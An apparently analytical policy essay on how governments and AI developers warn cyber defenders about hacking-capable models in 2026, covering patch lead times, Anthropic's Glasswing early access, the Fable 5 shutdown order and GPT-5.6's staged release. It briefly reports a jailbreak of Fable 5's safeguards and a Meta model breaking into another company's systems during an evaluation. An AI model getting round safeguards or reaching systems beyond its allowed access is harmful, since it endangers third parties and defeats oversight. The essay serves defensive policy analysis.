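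The reporting gap is widest for open-weight models. The August framework leaves them out, the developers of the strongest ones are in China, and no one can withdraw them after release. Defenders will mostly learn about them from tests run by AISI and CAISI. This worked fairly well for Kimi K3, because the two institutes published a joint assessment in the month of its release. This approach depends on the institutes having enough money and staff whenever a new model appears, and on their testing it before attackers use it.

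Reporting arrangements outside Europe are also weak on changes in a model after its release. CAISI can retest a public model, but no American rule requires the developer to report that a new scaffold or a larger token budget has made the model better at hacking. Nobody has to report near misses either. Nolan recounts how Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model broke into another company's systems after the testing firm Irregular misconfigured an evaluation. Meta disclosed the incident, which revealed a good deal about what the model could do, but it may not have met California's definition of a critical safety incident because nobody died and the damage fell far short of a billion dollars.

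The last gap is that, if the NSA designated a model, the order would not oblige it to tell a hospital, a small software company or an allied government. The trusted partners would know, but they are mostly large organisations with their own security teams. A small utility would have to notice that its suppliers were issuing patches more often and guess the reason.

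## Using the warning before attackers have the capability

A warning helps only if people can act on it before attackers get a model of similar ability. A small utility might install updates faster, take old equipment off the internet or turn on multi-factor login. A software company could search its own code for flaws and fix them, and the AI developer could hold back the model.

### A lead-time budget

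The main dates for Mythos Preview are public. Forrest (2026), in *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released*, gives several of them.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after staff got the model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff get an early version | 24 February | 0 |
| The US government first hears of it | Unknown | Unknown |
| A leak reveals that the model exists | End of March | About 35 |
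| Partners get access | 7 April | 42 |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5 with safeguards | 9 June | 105 |
| An open-weight model catches up (estimate) | 7 August to 7 November | 164 to 256 |

The last row adds four to seven months, the gap AISI measured for open-weight models, to the announcement date. Forrest notes that Anthropic said it was working with the federal government in the spring, but gives no date for the first notice.

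According to Platformer, a misconfigured website exposed a draft announcement warning that coming models would exploit flaws far faster than defenders could respond. The leak let attackers read about the model before most defenders could use it.

Defenders have to confirm that a flaw is real, write a patch and get people to install it. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. By convention, the finder then waits about 45 days before publishing details so that users can update, but many users take longer. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that Moody's had found exploited flaws typically take three months to patch.

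If attackers get the capability after *L* days, and defenders need *v* days to verify a flaw, *p* to patch it and *i* to install the patch, then the last day on which finding the flaw still helps is

$$F = L - (v + p + i)$$

The table assumes a week for verification, which is a guess, and two weeks for the patch. Day 0 is 7 April, when partners got the model.

| Time to install | Attackers have it after 63 days | After 122 days | After 214 days |
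|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Day 28 | Day 87 | Day 179 |
| 45 days | 3 days too late | Day 56 | Day 148 |
| 90 days | 48 days too late | Day 11 | Day 103 |

In the first and worst case, someone gets past all of Fable 5's safeguards on the day of its release. The other two cases use the estimates that open-weight models will catch up in four or seven months. If an open-weight model catches up in four months and users take 90 days to install patches, only flaws found in the first 11 days get fixed in time.

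Faster installation can therefore matter more than an earlier warning. Cutting installation time from 90 days to 14 gains 76 days, whereas giving partners the model on the day Anthropic's staff got it would have gained 42.

The two-week average may understate how long patches take. By late May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and the average covers only finished patches, so it leaves out slow ones still in progress. But a hospital could start on basic defences such as multi-factor login the day it was warned, because they don't require a patch or knowledge of any particular flaw.

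### Who got Mythos Preview early

Project Glasswing was the first large attempt to use such a head start. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Broadcom, Nvidia, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and let them scan their own code and open-source code. The model cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but Anthropic's credits covered much of the use. Anthropic also gave $4 million to organisations that maintain open-source projects, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

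Anthropic then widened access in steps. It invited about 150 more organisations in early June, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. By October it had merged Glasswing with its scheme for vetting security professionals and offered three tiers of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (2026).

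After a month, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. These ratings may be too high. Outside reviewers checked some of the flaws in open-source code that had been rated serious, and confirmed that 91% were real but only 62% were serious.

Mozilla's figure is more useful because it counts fixes. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Business customers of another Anthropic tool used the weaker Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to the fact that they were fixing their own code, which companies can do without asking anyone.

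### The ledger of open-source flaws

The results were much poorer for open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic publishes a dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source projects, with a ledger of each flaw it has reported or plans to report. The table compares the May figures, some of which come from a mailing-list post on Openwall (2026), with the figures Anthropic (2026) published in November.

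| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The security firm VulnCheck puts the share of flaws fixed lower, at about 4%. It bases this on the ledger, which marks 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the result a "staggering failure" and notes that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November.

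Both counts come from Anthropic's data. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, a German comparison of the two, explains that the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report, and that the ledger marks only 217 of these as fixed. The larger count measures repair better. It also shows faster progress. The dashboard showed 421 patches in September, according to Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, so maintainers had patched 208 more flaws by November, not 15. Neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products.

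Anthropic had not answered VulnCheck's criticism when *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) was published, but its earlier publications partly address it. In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most flaws were still within the usual 90 days before publication, some maintainers patched without announcing it, and the people who fix software were already overloaded. In October, Anthropic added in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it didn't have enough people to check what its models found.

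The first reason no longer applies. Even if all 629 patches had gone to the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would still have been unpatched in November. That figure doesn't account for reports that Anthropic later withdrew or marked as duplicates. The third reason looks right. From 22 May to November, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic reported no more.

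Some of those reports don't require a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them directly to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, received 45 reports and had assessed 34 when Anthropic wrote. According to Poireault, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. Cornelißen notes that since late October, curl has required reports of low and medium severity to be posted publicly, because so many were arriving from all sources. If an early-access programme sends reports faster than people can read them, a project may lose some of the privacy that coordinated disclosure was meant to provide.

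Checking reports before sending them seems to help. Cornelißen's own, much smaller project sent maintainers 120 AI-found flaws, each with a reproducible demonstration, and they have fixed 80% of them. It is unclear how well this would work for thousands of reports. Cornelißen and VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, both have a stake in the comparison.

AI is not yet dependable at patching difficult flaws, although using it would be an obvious way to catch up. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six complex, serious flaws. The models seldom closed every known route of attack without also changing how the software behaved. These six hard cases are weak evidence about routine bugs, which may be where business customers had their success. For serious flaws, a skilled engineer still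 has to review the patch.

VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and treats this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. The low number could also mean that private reporting worked and users had patches before attackers knew where to look. To tell which explanation is right, someone would need to compare the exploitation rate for these flaws with the rate for flaws of similar severity that other people found.

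Glasswing gave extra time mainly to organisations that could repair their own products. If a government gets another warning like this, it would probably help open-source software more by paying people to check reports and write patches than by paying for more scans. Anthropic has begun to support a foundation project that helps maintainers sort through reports.

### The order of 12 June

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 became public, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

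Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, says this was the first time the government used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The department probably relied on its power to impose a licence requirement by letter, without public rulemaking. Rozenshtein finds that basis plausible, but it is unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export.

The government's case rests on a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated one that made Fable 5 usable as a cyber weapon. According to reports, the partner was Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. An unnamed White House official told Politico that export controls were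 a last resort after hours of pleading.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account. The company said the demonstration had revealed a few minor, already known flaws, which public models such as GPT-5.5 could find without a jailbreak. The US government, AISI and others had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours before release, and nobody had found a way to unlock the model's hacking skills in general. Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of the problem. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a clear legal process.

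Giving the jailbroken Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 the same hacking tasks could have settled much of the dispute by showing whether Fable 5 got further. Neither side published such a comparison. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported Anthropic's view in an open letter, but that is weak evidence if they hadn't seen the demonstration. Anthropic had also conceded that someone would probably break the safeguards completely one day, so it needed an agreed plan for a serious jailbreak even if this one was trivial.

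The suspension lasted until 30 June, and Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on 1 July. In return, the company agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Defenders who had Mythos 5 also lost it in the suspension, and only approved American organisations got it back. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries had lost the models with no notice and no contractual remedy.

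The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) proposes a process for future shutdowns. The Commerce Department would publish the level of danger that justifies an order, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. CAISI would have to make a written finding before the department could act. Congress would see the finding within 48 hours, and an emergency order would lapse after 30 days unless the government produced new evidence.

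The written finding would have made the most difference, because someone would have had to test the disputed claim. Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, too little time to appeal. The 30-day limit would have changed nothing, since the shutdown lasted 19 days.

A prepared process should also include steps short of a shutdown. When Fable 5's filters blocked a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 usually answered it instead. Anthropic could perhaps have sent all security-related work to Opus 4.8 for a few days while CAISI repeated the demonstration. That would have annoyed customers who already found the filters too strict, but they could still have used Fable 5 for everything else. The plan would have worked only if the filters could still recognise security-related requests, which a serious jailbreak might prevent.

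### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks later, the White House offices for cyber policy and science policy asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the government's first such request before an American model's release. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), officials wanted intelligence agencies to identify threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the model.

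On 26 June, about 20 companies got access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each of them and that OpenAI had been previewing the model to officials for a month. OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's case, according to Fortune (2026). But *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that OpenAI objected to making government approval of customers a lasting practice, because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others. Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) reports that the White House cleared the model after technical tests and that OpenAI set the general release for 9 July.

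The limited release gave defenders 13 days, roughly enough to write one patch for a flaw found on the first day, but not for anyone to install it. Counting the month of previews, the government had about six weeks' notice. It could have used that time to tell defenders to hurry, but it is unclear whether it did. The delay was still much less disruptive than withdrawing a model that customers had already built into their work.

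### Choosing a response

A government or company that gets a warning has five main options, and it can combine them.

| Response | What it gains | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Saves effort if the alarm is false | Defenders can't get the lost time back |
| Alert defenders | Helps against every developer's models | Useless without instructions; word may leak |
| Give defenders access first | They can find and fix flaws before attackers | Everyone else waits, and maintainers may be swamped |
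| Improve misuse filters | The public can use the model for other work | Blocks some honest security work; fails for open weights |
| Delay the release | Makes time for the other responses | Gains little if nobody uses the time |

Doing nothing is reasonable when a repeat test shows that the new model adds little to what attackers already have. Alerting defenders is the best default because it requires few resources and is the only one of the five options that also works for a model another company has already published.

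In a proposal published by Aspen Digital, four Comcast employees argue that a developer shouldn't decide alone who gets early access. They want public rules on who is eligible, what participants must do in return, in what order access widens, who coordinates it, and who sets and enforces the terms of use. They would base eligibility on how much harm an organisation's failure would do to national security, the economy or public safety.

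Without such rules, they expect whole sectors to go unprotected, because no developer knows all the software that power stations or telephone networks run on. They also expect excluded companies to suspect favouritism. JPMorganChase was a Glasswing launch partner, and a rival bank without access could only guess why. Comcast runs communications networks and would probably qualify under these criteria, so its employees are not neutral, but the five questions are sensible. Glasswing's public terms partly answered the second and third and left the choice of partners to Anthropic.

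Filters work better when the developer also watches for misuse. Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and acknowledged that this put some customers off. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in September the company introduced a system for businesses that automatically monitors for misuse without retaining their data.

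On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment, though no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI.

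The release pause matters most for hacking because it lasts until the filters are good enough, not until a fixed date. Outsiders could judge it more easily if Anthropic said how good the filters must be. The 14-day wait gives testers more time than the 24-hour review that preceded wide staff use of Mythos Preview, but it covers only one kind of internal use. The training delay will probably do little by itself. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days.

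### Public warnings

A government can also warn everyone at once. On 22 June, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated "in months, not years" (Computer Weekly, *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*, 2026). They urged governments and businesses to prepare quickly (CBS News, *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years*, 2026).

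This revealed little, because Anthropic had already described the capability publicly in April. It also reached organisations that no developer would have picked as a partner. But it came 76 days after that announcement and 46 days before the earliest date on which an open-weight model might catch up. An organisation that needed three months to install patches could not have finished by then, even if it had started the same day.

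On 27 August, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were among more than a hundred people who signed an open letter about a "limited window" for strengthening defences. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026) lists hospitals and technology firms among the likely targets. The letter came very late for Mythos Preview, but a week before the release of GPT-6 Astra and 20 days after OpenAI had said it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical. Some of the signatories sell the models they were warning about, so they have inside knowledge but also a commercial interest in making the models sound powerful.

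Any effect of either warning is hard to trace. GPT-5.6 went to a small group of companies four days after the Five Eyes statement, but officials had already been discussing the model for weeks. Six developers made safety commitments at the White House in late September, but those covered their own models, not other organisations' defences. Moody's reported in October that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, but its data may predate both warnings.

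A warning would be easier to act on and evaluate if it included a target. The agencies could ask operators of critical services to install patches for exploited flaws within 14 days, then publish how many did.

### Whether restriction buys enough time

Critics object that holding back one model achieves little when rivals and open-weight models soon catch up. Evidence from 2026 partly supports this objection, since several other closed models had roughly matched Mythos Preview's exploit skill by July.

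But the government testers had switched off those models' safeguards, so they measured more capability than the public could use. Even if five companies have such a model, criminals still don't have its full capability if all five filter its use well. The more important date is when someone publishes an open-weight model of similar ability, because users can remove any safeguards it has. Kimi K3's original safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks even in the official test.

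When attackers get the capability depends on the skill. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and scheduled the release of its weights for 27 July, 111 days after Glasswing began. By then an open model could occasionally take over a weakly defended network, but it still couldn't write the hardest exploits. Restricting Mythos Preview therefore gave defenders at most about three and a half months against simple network attacks, and longer against the most difficult exploits. The slowest defenders in the budget above also need three and a half months to deal with a flaw found on the first day.

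Defenders got much less notice of Kimi K3 itself. AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July, four days before the weights were due. Alerts about open-weight models from abroad often can't come much earlier, so defenders have to prepare based on what the closed models could do months before.

Restricting Mythos Preview helped, but the gain was small compared with the work left to do. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a browser that millions of people use, and open-source maintainers patched several hundred more flaws, but thousands of other reported flaws remained unpatched. More months of restriction would have helped organisations like Mozilla most, while the volunteer maintainers needed more people.

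Restriction can also backfire when it keeps the model from defenders. The June order cut off everyone's access to Mythos 5, and the settlement restored it only to approved American organisations, although people all over the world maintain the software that Americans use. Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access and to keep open-weight models in reserve in case the US government cuts them off again. But a British hospital that lost access would then have to defend itself with the same open-weight models that its attackers can download.
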